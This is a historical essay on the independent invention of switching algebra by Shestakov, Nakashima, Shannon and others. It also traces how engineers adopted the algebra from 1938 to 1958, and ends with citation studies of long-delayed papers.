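Shestakov set out the algebra in a typescript called "Relays and Relay Circuits", which Boris Biryukov published from the archive long afterwards. He wrote a + b for contacts in parallel, ab for contacts in series, 1 for closed and 0 for open, the reverse of Nakashima's and Shannon's convention. He covered only circuits that return to their normal state when the signal ends, which excludes self-holding relays.

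He checked each law by finding which signals operate a circuit. A signal is a combination of relays that operate together. For the law ab + ac = a(b + c), both sides respond to the same three signals: a with b, a with c, and all three relays together. He then let one letter stand for both a circuit and the set of signals that operate it. Two circuits in parallel respond to any signal in either set, and two in series respond only to signals in both.

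This is very close to Boole's starting point in 1847, except that the classes contain signals instead of objects. It also shows why a designer needs Jevons's plus sign. The signal abc belongs to both the class for ab and the class for ac, and Boole's rules did not allow adding classes that overlap.

Shestakov knowingly borrowed from logic. He wrote that he would use the language of the algebra of logic for brevity, and he called a + a = a and a + ab = a by their names in logic, the laws of tautology and absorption. He also called the distributive law the associative law, one of several slips that lead Biryukov to think Shestakov never regarded the text as finished.

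Shestakov wanted an algebra for electrical components in general, and relays were only the simplest case. A component's conductance measures how easily it lets current pass. Components with conductances g and h have a joint conductance of g + h in parallel and gh/(g + h) in series, so two components of conductance 2 give 4 in parallel and 1 in series. If conductances can only be zero or infinite, the formulas reduce (taking limits) to "or" for parallel and "and" for series, and two equal components have the same conductance together as one does alone. According to Biryukov, Shestakov attached little importance to this special case, which was the part relay designers could use.

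### How firm the date of 1935 is

The typescript has the year 1935 handwritten on it, which is weak evidence by itself because anyone could have added it later. A 1935 report by Glivenko, the main part of which Biryukov and Shakhov reproduce, is stronger evidence. Glivenko wrote that Shestakov had completed his method for circuits whose resistances are infinitely small or infinitely large, and had partial results for finite ones. He added that Shestakov had put the problem of simplifying circuits into mathematical form, that solving it was the next task, and that the basic procedure came from mathematical logic.

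This account of the report comes from a 1968 letter by a former dean of the physics faculty, who was defending the faculty's claim to the discovery. His motive calls for some caution, but it would be odd for him to invent such a detailed progress report, including an unsolved problem.

Two later documents support the claim that Shestakov worked independently. In March 1938 the university sent his dissertation to Valentin Kovalenkov, the editor of the journal *Automation and Remote Control*, and asked him to be an examiner. Shannon submitted his paper that same month and presented it in June, so Shestakov can't have taken the algebra from Shannon's paper even if every document from 1935 is wrong. In April 1940 Shestakov mentioned "Relays and Relay Circuits" in his diary, so the typescript existed by then.

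Shestakov defended the dissertation on 28 September 1938 and published part of it in 1941. Levin asks why he waited six years to publish, which put his priority in doubt. Shestakov's low opinion of the relay case may largely explain the delay. He became anxious about publication only in 1940, when V. A. Rozenberg, the chief engineer of a Leningrad design office, published an article in Kovalenkov's journal on transforming groups of contacts. Shestakov thought the article overlapped heavily with his dissertation and even more with the typescript. Rozenberg denied knowing his work. The journal refused to print Shestakov's complaint and replied that only a court could settle the matter.

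Rozenberg may have been another independent inventor, but he can't safely be counted as one because he published after Shannon's paper had appeared, in a journal whose editor had been sent the dissertation two years earlier.

Shestakov also said that he had not known Ehrenfest's review when he began. Biryukov, Verstin and Levin report this but also claim that he started from Ehrenfest's ideas, which is hard to reconcile unless he learned of them second-hand. Biryukov and Shakhov say more clearly that he found the review after having his own idea. The method in his typescript does not depend on Ehrenfest, who had raised a question but offered no algebra.

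### Zuse's conditions and Piesch's articles

Konrad Zuse (1910–1995) trained as a civil engineer and wanted a machine to do the long calculations the job involved. In 1936 he began to build one in his parents' flat in Berlin. The Z1, as he later called it, used thin metal plates that slid between two positions. One plate could push another only if a third had moved a pin into place to couple them. Two couplings in a row worked like two contacts in series, because the movement got through only if both pins were in place.

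Zuse developed rules for combining such yes-or-no conditions, which he called *Bedingungskombinatorik*, the combinatorics of conditions. By his later account, he learned only afterwards that logicians already had this calculus, and he then studied the textbook by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann. The conditions were not specific to mechanical plates or relay contacts, so he could keep a logical design and change the hardware. His Z3 of 1941 did its arithmetic with relays. He did not publish the calculus at the time, so the evidence for his invention comes from private manuscripts from the late 1930s and his memory.

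Johanna Piesch (1898–1992) was a physicist who had worked for the Austrian post and telegraph administration, which brought her into contact with telephone equipment. In 1939 she published two articles in the German journal *Archiv für Elektrotechnik*. One presented a general theory of switching circuits based on Boolean algebra, and the other dealt with simplifying such circuits. Shannon's paper and shortened English versions of Nakashima's were in print by then. She may have worked without knowing of them, but the publication dates aren't enough to establish that.

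| Inventor | Earliest dated algebra | First publication | Knew the logic at the start? | Reason for interest in switches | Independent of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shestakov | 1935 | 1941 | yes | a general algebra of electrical components | yes |
| Nakashima | December 1936 (theorems in words, 1935) | December 1936 | no | telephone exchanges | yes |
| Shannon | August 1937 | 1938 | yes | control circuit of the differential analyser | yes |
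| Zuse | late 1930s | none at the time | no | his own calculating machines | probably |
| Piesch | 1939 | 1939 | yes | telephone equipment | unproven |

### Who knew of whom

Nakashima is not among the four references in Shannon's paper, and he does not appear in Shannon's thesis. Some encyclopedia pages nevertheless say that Shannon built on his work. The Fandom Computer Wiki's page on the thesis, for example, claims that the paper "cited and elaborated on" Nakashima's earlier work. Shannon did refer to Nakashima in a 1949 paper, *The Synthesis of Two-Terminal Switching Circuits*. Someone may have confused the two papers, though that is a guess.

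The dates make it unlikely that Shannon borrowed from Nakashima, though a missing citation doesn't prove that he had never read Nakashima's work. When Shannon signed his thesis, the only part of that work available in English was the theorems stated in words. Nakashima's algebra appeared in English in February 1938, shortly before Shannon submitted his paper on 1 March, but Shannon's thesis already contained the paper's algebra.

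Nakashima and Shannon both made the unusual choice of adding hindrances in series. Biryukov, Verstin and Levin find Shannon's choice strange for an engineer, who normally cares about whether a signal gets through, and wonder whether he wanted to set himself apart from some other approach. If so, it can't have been Nakashima's, which used the same convention, and it probably wasn't Shestakov's, which was still unpublished. Shannon's own explanation, that hindrance resembles impedance, is enough, and the resemblance would have appealed to Nakashima too.

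Borrowing in the other direction is even less plausible. Nakashima published his algebra eight months before Shannon finished the thesis, and Shestakov had nothing in print for either of them to read. Biryukov and Shakhov also conclude that the three men worked independently.

It is less clear who came first. Levin, writing with Biryukov and Verstin, compares the three men by five criteria based on publication dates, dissertations and content, excluding manuscripts and talks. He puts Nakashima first in relay theory on all five. Biryukov rejects this approach as too formal and thinks historians should also count seminar reports, manuscripts and referees' opinions. When a university newspaper reported in 1983 that Shestakov had published a year before Shannon, Shestakov wrote in to correct it, pointing out that Shannon had submitted his paper almost seven months before Shestakov defended his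 dissertation.

Levin's rule has the advantage, for awarding credit, that anyone can check a publication date. Biryukov's is better for estimating how long the idea would have taken to appear without a particular person, because an unpublished invention still shows that somebody else could make it. An unpublished invention can also influence other people's work. According to the Institute of Control Sciences' *Mikhail A. Gavrilov*, the engineer heard Shestakov talk about relay algebra at a Moscow seminar in 1938. Gavrilov thought the idea was revolutionary and suspected that Shestakov didn't see it that way. In the early 1940s he began to build a design method on Shestakov's and Shannon's work.

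### Merton on discoveries that are due

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that independent discovery is the normal pattern in science. With Elinor Barber he examined 264 cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and the rest involved more. He thought the real number was much higher, because a scientist who sees a result in print usually drops their own work on it without telling anyone. On this view, many discoveries credited to one person would have had several discoverers if the first had been slower.

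Merton argued that discoveries become almost inevitable once enough knowledge has accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem. Individual ability still counts in his account. A great scientist makes many discoveries that others would eventually have made, and so does the work of a whole group.

His critics replied that people create such clusters by describing discoveries loosely. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that lists of duplicate inventions put different devices under one general name. The historian Thomas Kuhn made a similar point in 1959 about the conservation of energy, which historians had credited to a dozen people between 1830 and 1850. He found that they had started from different problems and often said different things, which only later physicists could recognise as parts of one law.

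The objection is partly right here, because "switching algebra" names what the five have in common, and they wanted it for different purposes. Shannon had the expansion theorem, the duals of bridge circuits and the track network for symmetric functions. Nakashima studied how contact timing changes in series and parallel paths, Shestakov was interested in finite resistances, and Zuse wanted to build a computer. Without Shannon, engineers would have lacked the track network for an unknown time, whatever the others had done.

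But Nakashima, Shannon and Shestakov shared a quite specific method. Each gave a contact one of two values, treated series and parallel connections as two operations, and used laws such as absorption to remove contacts. An engineer could translate any of these laws from one man's papers into another's by exchanging 0 with 1 and sums with products. Unlike Kuhn's dozen physicists, they did not need anyone to explain decades later that they had found the same thing. The algebra itself is therefore a real case of independent discovery.

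### What removing one inventor would have changed

If k people independently reach a result within T years, a new inventor arrives about every T/k years on average, so losing one should delay the result by about that long. This rough estimate is the report's own and does not come from its sources.

| Cases counted | Period | k | T in years | T/k in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shestakov, Nakashima and Shannon, by earliest dated algebra | January 1935 to August 1937 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
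| The same three, by publication | December 1936 to 1941 | 3 | about 4.5 | 1.5 |
| All five in the earlier table, by earliest dated algebra | 1935 to 1939 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The answers range from about ten months to a year and a half, out of a full wait of 83 years. One year is slightly more than one per cent of that wait.

Removing the three confirmed cases one at a time gives a similar result. Without Shestakov, the earliest dated algebra would be Nakashima's, up to two years later, and the date of first publication would not change. Without Nakashima, the first publication would be Shannon's, about a year and a half later. Without Shannon, neither date would change, but English-speaking engineers would not have had the fullest account.

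The formula assumes that inventors appear at a constant rate, and they clearly did not. Three in 2.6 years is slightly more than one a year. At that rate, the 29 years between Molina's relay translator of 1906 and Shestakov's typescript should have produced more than thirty inventors of a switching algebra, but none is known. Something raised the rate sharply by the mid-1930s, so the formula can describe only the years after that change.

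The rate is also imprecise within those years. Even if it was constant, a count of three is compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 inventors in such a period (95 per cent confidence interval), or from one every four years to one every four months. The period was chosen to begin and end with an inventor, which makes the rate look higher than it was. But some inventors are also missing from the count, because anyone who was close to the result in 1939 and then read Shannon's paper had no reason to finish.

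The calculation therefore can't show what raised the rate, so the translator claim can still be defended. Perhaps more people knew both logic and circuits by the 1930s, and the cluster appeared because such translators had become common.

An earlier Russian case suggests that this would not have been enough. In 1923 Nikolai Gersevanov, a civil engineer who had learned the algebra from Couturat's book, applied it to the safety of structures. For example, a heavy foundation that would float in liquid soil of the same density is safe in real soil, but one that would sink may also be safe. Gersevanov used the algebra to keep track of long chains of such one-way conditions, because it is easy to argue in a circle or confuse a condition with its converse. He was a translator in the full sense and had a worked method, but the publisher printed only 300 copies. Biryukov and Shakhov, who describe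 the work, know of no follow-up, even in the school of soil mechanics that Gersevanov founded.

It is more telling that Nakashima did not know the logic, and neither, by his own account, did Zuse. A growing supply of translators can't explain their work, but the growing size and complexity of switching systems can. Without Shestakov, Shannon and Piesch, the three people in the table who began with logic, Nakashima would still have published his algebra in December 1936, so the date of first publication would be the same. The earliest dated version would be up to two years later than it was.

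This calculation covers only the years when the inventors were at work. As early as 1920, automatic exchanges were already spreading, but nobody is known to have been working on an algebra for them. The most a translator could have achieved then depends on when relay circuits became complicated enough to need an algebra.

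## How the algebra became ordinary engineering practice, 1938 to 1958

After Shannon published his paper in 1938, most engineers went on designing circuits as before. In *The engineer's 'peculiar sort of frustration' with Shannon's Boolean algebra* (2016), Bullynck estimates that it took about a decade to make the algebra practical. He explains in his 2019 study that it suited only a few situations, and that engineers had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how. It became more generally useful only once there were standard situations to apply it to.

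This is at odds with the usual account. Herman Goldstine, who had helped lead the project that built the electronic computer ENIAC, wrote in 1972 that Shannon's paper helped change circuit design "from an art to a science". Holbrook and Brown made much the same claim about relay circuits at Bell Labs. All of them were writing more than thirty years after the event. The Bell Labs engineer Seth Washburn is a better witness, because he wrote at the time and had just co-written a textbook on circuit design. In *An application of Boolean algebra to the design of electronic switching circuits* (1953), he calls the algebra worthwhile and, in some cases, exceedingly effective, but concedes that after 15 years it still could not solve many of a designer's problems.

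Bullynck relied mainly on published papers, technical reports and patents from Bell Labs, MIT and Harvard, and did not use engineers' notebooks. He could therefore have missed people who used the algebra without writing about it. George Stibitz and Samuel Williams, who developed Bell's relay calculators, never published their method of building them from basic units. The war also delayed publication. Shannon had the main results of his second paper on circuits by 1940, but the paper appeared only in 1949. The algebra thus took roughly a decade to become practical in print, but some engineers may have been using it earlier.

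### What the equations left out

Shannon's equations give the number of contacts in a circuit but don't account for how many each relay has to carry. A relay can operate only a limited number of contacts because its magnet must move them all. Boole's expansion theorem tends to distribute contacts unevenly among relays. Expanding about relays X, Y and Z in turn can take one pair of make and break contacts on X, two on Y and four on Z. The algebra also allows the designer to expand about Y before Z in one half of the circuit and Z before Y in the other. The total is still seven pairs, but Y and Z now need three each.

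The algebra also does not distinguish a contact that will wear out in a few years from one that will last for decades. Holbrook and Brown recount that Bell Labs' first relay calculator lacked much of the contact protection that was standard in telephone exchanges. Late in the war it had to stop for two days while its badly worn contacts were replaced.

Timing was a further problem, because removing a branch that is redundant in the algebra can cause brief interruptions in the current, as in the earlier lamp circuit.

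*An Application of Boolean Algebra to Switching Circuit Design* (1952), a paper in Bell's technical journal, describes contact networks that were increasingly laborious to design, especially where engineers had cut the number of relays almost to the minimum. Using fewer relays makes the contact network more complicated. A circuit that must distinguish sixteen situations can use one relay for each and needs hardly any contact network. It can also use only four relays, but then it needs a contact network to distinguish the relays' combinations.

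Nobody had a method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. In *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), Shannon described working out what a given circuit does as comparatively simple. Finding the best circuit for a given job, he wrote, is in general harder and matters more in practice. David Huffman of MIT had the same difficulty, remarking in *The Synthesis of Sequential Switching Circuits* (1954) that it isn't always easy to be sure that no network is better than the one already found.

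### A map for finding redundant contacts

Huffman credits G. A. Montgomerie with describing in 1948 what is now called a table of combinations, a concise way to specify a combinational circuit. The table lists every state of the relays and whether the circuit should conduct in each. This gives designers a common starting point, since two circuits that look different are equivalent if they have the same table. Designers must then find a small circuit that matches the table.

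Rounding a decimal number provides an example. Suppose a relay machine stores each decimal digit on four relays, A, B, C and D, which stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1. The digit 5 then operates B and D. A contact network should close when the digit is 5 or more, so that the machine can round up. With 1 for a closed circuit and a product for contacts in series, the table gives one product for each digit from 5 to 9:

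A′BC′D + A′BCD′ + A′BCD + AB′C′D′ + AB′C′D

Built as written, this takes 20 contacts. The Karnaugh map, which Maurice Karnaugh of Bell Labs published in 1953, arranges the same sixteen states in a grid:

| | C = 0, D = 0 | C = 0, D = 1 | C = 1, D = 1 | C = 1, D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | – | – | – | – |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |

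The rows and columns are ordered so that only one relay changes at each step, including the step from the last back to the first. The dashes mark the numbers 10 to 15, which never occur as decimal digits, so the designer can treat each dash as either 0 or 1.

If two neighbouring squares both hold a 1, the relay that changes between them doesn't matter. The squares for 5 and 7 differ only in C, so A′BC′D + A′BCD = A′BD. This is Jevons's law AB + Ab = A, which the designer can now apply by eye. If all the dashes count as 0, three such pairs cover the five 1s:

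A′BD + A′BC + AB′C′

That is three terms instead of five, and nine contacts instead of 20. If the dashes count as 1, the pairs grow into larger blocks. The bottom two rows form a block of eight squares in which only A stays the same. Two overlapping blocks of four in the middle rows give BD and BC. The result is

A + BD + BC = A + B(C + D)

The left-hand side still has three terms, a saving of two, but only five letters. Factoring out B leaves four contacts, one on each relay.

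A map also shows some of the timing problems. If no block covers both of two neighbouring 1s, the circuit may open briefly when the relay that distinguishes them changes state. Adding a block that covers both prevents this. In the lamp circuit, the extra block corresponds to the third branch, which was redundant in the algebra.

Karnaugh had improved a chart that Edward Veitch published in 1952. Veitch's chart did not always place states that differ by one relay next to each other. It was similar to the grid for logic that Allan Marquand published in 1881, so engineers had reinvented a diagram that had been in print for about seventy years. A colleague who knew the old logic journals might have spared them the work.

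### Quine, McCluskey and the limits of a sure method

Maps work well up to about six letters, after which neighbouring states become hard to see. In 1952 the Harvard logician Willard Van Orman Quine published a method for simplifying logical formulas that doesn't depend on spotting neighbours by eye, and in 1956 the engineer Edward McCluskey turned it into a more orderly procedure using tables. The first step is to write each state as a string of digits. In the rounding circuit, 5 is 0101 and 7 is 0111. They differ in one place, so they merge into 01–1, which stands for A′BD. The unused states 13 and 15 merge into 11–1 in the same way. These two results also differ in one place, so they merge into –1–1, or BD.

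The procedure repeats this until nothing more merges, then selects the smallest set of results that covers every required state. A person or computer program that follows it correctly will find a simplest sum of products, which Shannon's laws did not guarantee. But the work can grow very quickly with the number of letters, mainly because the final selection may involve a great many possibilities.

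The simplest sum of products also does not always give the smallest circuit. For the rounding circuit it has five letters, but four contacts are enough. The difference is larger for Shannon's selective circuit, which should operate when one, three or four of its four relays have operated. No two of the seven states in which it should be open are neighbours, so no terms merge and all 28 contacts remain. Shannon had found a network with 14. Designers still needed ingenuity for relay networks with bridges or shared tracks.

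### Equations for circuits that remember

A map describes only combinational circuits, and computers also need sequential ones to count and to store numbers. In *The Use of Boolean Algebra in Logical Design*, a note for MIT's Digital Computer Laboratory, Jeffrey and Reed (1952) complained that Shannon's theory ignored time and so was little help with counters and adders. This is too harsh. Shannon's thesis contains equations with delays, though he had no general method for designing circuits with them.

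The method that Irving Reed developed starts from the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores a 0 or a 1. It has one input that sets it to 1 and another that clears it to 0. If neither receives a pulse, it stays as it is, and if both do, it changes to the opposite value. With s and c for the two inputs, A for the present value and T for the time between pulses, a single equation describes all of this:

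A(t + T) = c′(t)A(t) + s(t)A′(t)

If both inputs are 1, for example, the first term disappears and the second leaves A′, the opposite value.

The designer then lists when each flip-flop has to change and simplifies the result with the ordinary algebra. A two-digit counter, for example, runs through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and starts again. The right-hand digit changes at every pulse, and the left-hand digit changes only if the right-hand one is 1. If the designer joins both inputs of each flip-flop, so that a pulse always reverses it, the counter needs only one "and" gate, which lets the pulse through to the left-hand flip-flop when the right-hand digit is 1.

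The same approach simplifies addition. If a flip-flop stores a digit of one number and the machine has to replace it with the sum digit, the flip-flop needs to change only when the other number's digit and the carry differ. To show that a novice could handle less familiar problems, Jeffrey and Reed also designed a three-digit counter that, depending on where it starts, alternates between 110 and 011, cycles through 010, 100 and 001, or stays at 101.

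Engineers using Jeffrey and Reed's equations still needed experience. Suppose a flip-flop should change only when exactly one of two pulses arrives. This seems to require two gates, two inverters and a mixer (Jeffrey and Reed's name for an "or" circuit), but an engineer can eliminate most of these by delaying one pulse and sending both to the flip-flop. If both arrive, the flip-flop changes twice and returns to its original state. Jeffrey and Reed could prove that the two circuits are equivalent, but they had no rule for finding where a delay would help.

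Huffman solved the more basic problem of how to write down precisely what a general sequential circuit should do. According to him, nobody had published a way to do this before. His flow table lists what happens for every input in every internal state. One of his small circuits has two input relays, X1 and X2, and a third relay, Y, that records whether X1 has ever operated. Operating X2 closes the output only if X1 has not operated first.

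| State of Y | No input | X2 only | X1 only | X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| released | output open | output closed | Y operates | Y operates |
| operated | output open | output open | output open | output open |

The designer first merges any rows that do the same job, then uses relays to represent the rows that remain. Here one relay is enough. The table shows that Y's coil should receive current if X1 has operated or Y itself already has, and that the output should close if X2 has operated and Y hasn't. In symbols,

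Y = x₁ + y and Z = x₂y′

where capital Y is the circuit that feeds the coil, small y is a make contact on the same relay, and Z is the output. Both are combinational problems, so the designer can simplify them with a map. Keeping coil and contact separate also solves the earlier difficulty with a relay that holds itself, where the equation reduced to X = X. If Y and y agree, the relay is stable. If they differ, it is about to move.

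Huffman could also predict trouble from what he called a race, in which two relays are due to move at once. In one of his examples, two relays are due to release, and the circuit ends in the same state whichever releases first. In another, the final state depends on which relay is faster, so two machines built from the same drawing could behave differently. A designer can find such cases on paper before building anything.

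George Mealy and Edward Moore, both at Bell Labs, took this further in 1955 and 1956, when the subject was becoming a theory of machines in general. They described a sequential machine by its states, inputs and outputs, without referring to relays. In Moore's version the output depends on the state alone, while in Mealy's it also depends on the input. Moore also worked out when two states are indistinguishable by any external experiment, in which case the designer can combine them.

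### Why the algebra suited electronic computers

Current can pass through a relay contact in either direction, which allows economical bridge circuits but also risks sneak circuits. In an electronic gate, signals pass only from the inputs to the output. Each "and", "or" or "not" in an expression becomes one gate, so an engineer can draw the circuit directly from the algebra. Gates also removed a limitation of the algebra when applied to relays, where the expressions left out a large class of cheaper circuits.

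Many computers also have a clock, a steady train of pulses that determines when flip-flops can change. Signals have time to settle between pulses, so their exact order usually doesn't matter. Jeffrey and Reed could therefore treat time as separate steps, and they assumed that somebody else had engineered the voltages well enough for 0 and 1 to describe them fairly. A clocked machine made from packaged gates is a good example of the standard situations Bullynck had in mind, because the engineers who design the packages deal with most of what the algebra leaves out.

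Engineers also changed what 0 and 1 stood for. Shannon had used 1 for an open circuit, which makes a plus sign mean a series connection. According to Bullynck, the British physicist Douglas Hartree was the first to suggest the reverse, in 1949, with 1 for closed, a product for series and a plus sign for parallel. Shestakov had in fact used this convention in his typescript of 1935, but few people outside Moscow could have known. (Bullynck's note also gives the rule 1 + 1 = 0 for this algebra. Two closed branches in parallel still conduct, so the rule must be 1 + 1 = 1.)

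With both conventions in use, a reader has to know which one a paper follows. Shannon used xy + z to mean x and y in parallel, with that pair in series with z, while Hartree used it to mean x and y in series, with that pair in parallel with z. Huffman compared the new quantity, transmission, to admittance, the inverse of impedance. The reversed convention suits gates better because an electronic signal usually represents 1 by a pulse or a high voltage, and there is no path to hinder. It also agrees with logic, where 1 normally means true.

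The first large computers do not appear to have depended on the algebra. Sugimoto (2010), in *Making Computers Logical*, a study of the popularizer Edmund Berkeley, points out that ENIAC and the Harvard Mark I worked in decimal, and that John von Neumann's 1945 draft on the design of the computer EDVAC did not mention Shannon's paper. She finds that few computer builders outside Bell Labs referred to the paper in the 1940s. They could have used the algebra without citing Shannon, but it is unlikely that they regarded his paper as the basis of their work.

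Relay machines could become very large without the algebra. The Model V that Bell Labs delivered in 1946 had about 9,000 relays, compared with just over a hundred in the control circuit that Shannon looked after at MIT. If Stibitz and Williams built the Model V from basic units, as they did their other calculators, nobody had to write equations for the whole machine.

The algebra appealed to engineers partly because it helped train new people. Jeffrey and Reed argued that it was worth as much to a computer designer as considerable experience, and that it would make beginners useful much sooner. Telephone companies had experienced relay designers who could teach recruits, but in the late 1940s almost everyone in electronic computing was new to the field. Designers applied a restricted form of Reed's methods to the MADDIDA and CADAC computers from the winter of 1947. MADDIDA was a digital version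 of the differential analyser, the machine that had led Shannon to the subject. The 1947 date comes from Reed himself, but it fits Bullynck's estimate of about a decade.

### Textbooks, courses and toy computers

*The Design of Switching Circuits* (1951), by William Keister, Alistair Ritchie and Seth Washburn, was the first textbook on the subject. It began as lecture notes for new engineers in the switching department of Bell Labs, where the most relays were in use. MIT then offered the same material to graduate students as a one-semester course. The 556-page book covered switching circuit design in general, for computers as well as telephone exchanges, so readers could learn the algebra together with the practical techniques needed to apply it. It was in its third printing by 1953.

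In the same year the staff of Harvard's Computation Laboratory published *Synthesis of electronic computing and control circuits* (1951), the book in which Howard Aiken used ordinary arithmetic instead of Boolean algebra. "Or" became x + y − xy, and "not x" became 1 − x. This spares the reader some new rules, but Jeffrey and Reed thought that each one saved cost an arithmetical trick. De Morgan's law (xy)′ = x′ + y′, for example, becomes

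1 − xy = (1 − x) + (1 − y) − (1 − x)(1 − y)

They also objected that part of an expression can have a meaningless value such as 2, the same problem that Jevons had removed from Boole's system.

Harvard's engineers had an unusually direct connection with logic. William Burkhart and Theodore Kalin built their electrical logic machine in 1947 to solve problems from Quine's course. Jeffrey and Reed name Burkhart and Kalin, along with Aiken, as the main developers of algebraic methods after Shannon. Quine was therefore teaching logic to future circuit designers several years before he published his own simplification method.

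Work at MIT similarly centred on Samuel Caldwell, who supervised the doctorates of Huffman and McCluskey. His 1958 textbook, *Switching Circuits and Logical Design*, brought much of this material together. Logicians and circuit designers now routinely read one another's work. Moore reviewed Caldwell's book for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which had also reviewed the Bell Labs book.

Edmund Berkeley brought the algebra to a wider public. He became fascinated by it as a student at Harvard, and in 1937, while working at an insurance company, he published a paper on using it to sort out the conditions in insurance contracts. He thought the subject was "waiting for a popularizer". The logician Alonzo Church put him in touch with Shannon in December 1940. After visiting Bell Labs the next summer, Berkeley tried to interest his employer, Prudential, in a relay computer, but the war and Bell's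 reluctance to build machines unrelated to telephones ended the plan.

Berkeley's book *Giant Brains* (1949) had sold more than 15,000 copies by 1958. He gave Burkhart and Kalin's small machine its own chapter, alongside chapters on the differential analyser and ENIAC, because it best supported his view of computers as devices for reasoning. Sugimoto thinks the book was probably where general readers first met Shannon's 1938 paper in connection with computers. Berkeley's *Algebra in Electronic Design*, published in *Radio-Electronics* in 1952, explained the algebra to hobbyists.

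He then turned to kits. His relay computer Simon, finished in 1950, cost about $300 in materials, too much for most people. The Geniac kit of 1955 replaced relays with discs that the user turned by hand. It came with a reprint of Shannon's paper and instructions for 33 experiments, more than ten of them taken directly from suggestions by Shannon and his colleague David Hagelbarger.

Berkeley probably had little effect on working engineers, who had better textbooks. He may have brought some students into the field, though nobody seems to have measured this. His clearest influence was on the popular history of computing. Sugimoto argues that Berkeley, who aimed to promote symbolic logic, wrote books that helped establish the belief that early computers grew out of Shannon's paper.

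### Two lags compared

When the algebra became routine depends on how we define routine use. A reasonable test is whether designers learn the algebra in training and authors can assume they know it.

| Evidence of use | Year | Years since Shannon's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reed's methods used in designing MADDIDA | 1947 | 9 |
| Bell Labs and Harvard books | 1951 | 13 |
| A Bell paper assumes that readers know the elementary algebra | 1955 | 17 |
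| Caldwell's textbook | 1958 | 20 |

*Boolean Matrices and the Design of Combinational Relay Switching Circuits* (1955), in the third row, is probably the best sign that specialists used the algebra routinely. Three years earlier, Jeffrey and Reed had still explained everything from the beginning, though for a different group of readers. By the early 1960s, Lytel told beginners that the algebra was the basis of all switching engineering. However, he was promoting his own subject, and many computer engineers still preferred diagrams into the 1970s.

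The lag of 13 to 20 years is better compared with the time relay designers had needed the algebra than with the full 83 years before Shannon's thesis. They had needed it for only the last seven to 31 of those years. If the true figure is seven, engineers took longer to adopt the algebra after Shannon made the connection than they had needed it before. The war explains some of the lag, but probably no more than five or six years.

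During the second lag, designers lacked methods for simplifying circuits and for designing sequential ones, and they lacked courses that taught these methods. A missing translator can't explain this lag the way people use one to explain the first, because Shannon had published in English, in an engineering society's journal. From 1941 he also worked at Bell Labs, among the people with the most use for his results.

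Some of the people who filled these gaps knew both fields. Quine's students took logic into a computer laboratory, and McCluskey adapted a logician's method for engineers. But Huffman had to invent his flow table, as Shannon had to invent his track network, because the flow table answered a question that logicians had no reason to ask.

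## What larger studies say about lags and people who link fields

One case can't show how much such delays usually depend on individuals. Other researchers have studied thousands or millions of cases, but with cruder measures than a historian would use, mostly citations and patents.

These studies bear on three claims about people who link fields, which are easy to confuse. Such people may have better ideas than others, they may lead a field to adopt a result sooner, and some of them may be irreplaceable, so that without them the field would have taken decades longer to adopt the result. None of these claims implies the next. Someone can have excellent ideas that nobody adopts, and a group can speed up adoption even if it would have done almost as well without any one member.

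### Papers that waited decades

Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes unnoticed for years and then suddenly becomes popular. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) looked for such papers among 22 million in the natural and social sciences. It gave every paper a score, whereas earlier searches had relied on arbitrary cut-offs, such as a minimum number of years unnoticed.

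The score compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its citations in its first year to its citations in the year it was cited most. For each year up to that peak, the shortfall below the line is divided by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The score is the sum of the results.

Suppose a paper has its best year at age ten, with 20 citations. If nobody cited it before then, the line rises by two a year, the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and the score is 90. If the paper had two citations in every year between the first and the best, the score drops to 36. If its citations grew steadily, the score is 0.

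For a paper with no citations at all until a peak of c citations at age t, the score is c(t − 1)/2. A paper can therefore rank high after a short sleep if its peak is high enough. The 1,000 top papers in the study all score about 318 or more. Such a paper needs 33 years to reach that score if it peaks at 20 citations a year, but only five if it peaks at 200.

Some delays were very long, however. Citations of Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, the way dissolved substances stick to surfaces, did not rise sharply until 2002. The same was true of a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on what is now called principal component analysis, a way to summarise many measurements with a few.

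Ke and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the top 1,000 papers got at least three quarters of their citations from other fields. Lower-scoring papers got a much smaller share of their citations from other fields. Three papers from the journal *Physical Review* ranked among the top 15 in all of science, but not near the top when Ke and colleagues counted only citations from physics journals.

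Chance doesn't explain such late popularity. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping each paper's total and the chronological order, no paper scored above 30, whereas with the actual citations a 1951 paper scored 1,722.

This fits the idea that results go unused until somebody carries them into another field, but Ke and colleagues left open what ends the delay. Some of their examples suggest that a new need, rather than a person, ended it. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide became popular in 2007, probably because physicists had isolated graphene, a one-atom layer of carbon, in 2004, and chemists wanted a way to make similar sheets in bulk. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, then became famous after Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used the network to test a method for finding groups. Before that,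 few people had such methods to test.

Citations are also a poor record of use. Statisticians were using principal component analysis long before 2002, while Pearson's paper on the method was still rarely cited. Shannon cited none of Boole's books on logic, so a citation count would have suggested that engineers were still not using Boole's algebra in 1938.

These data also can't show how many useful results are still waiting, because they include only papers that have already woken up. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, summarises his earlier finding that the chance of waking falls rapidly as a deep sleep gets longer. A result that engineers have ignored for 80 years is therefore not "due" for discovery. The famous long waits may be rare exceptions, with many more papers never picked up at all.

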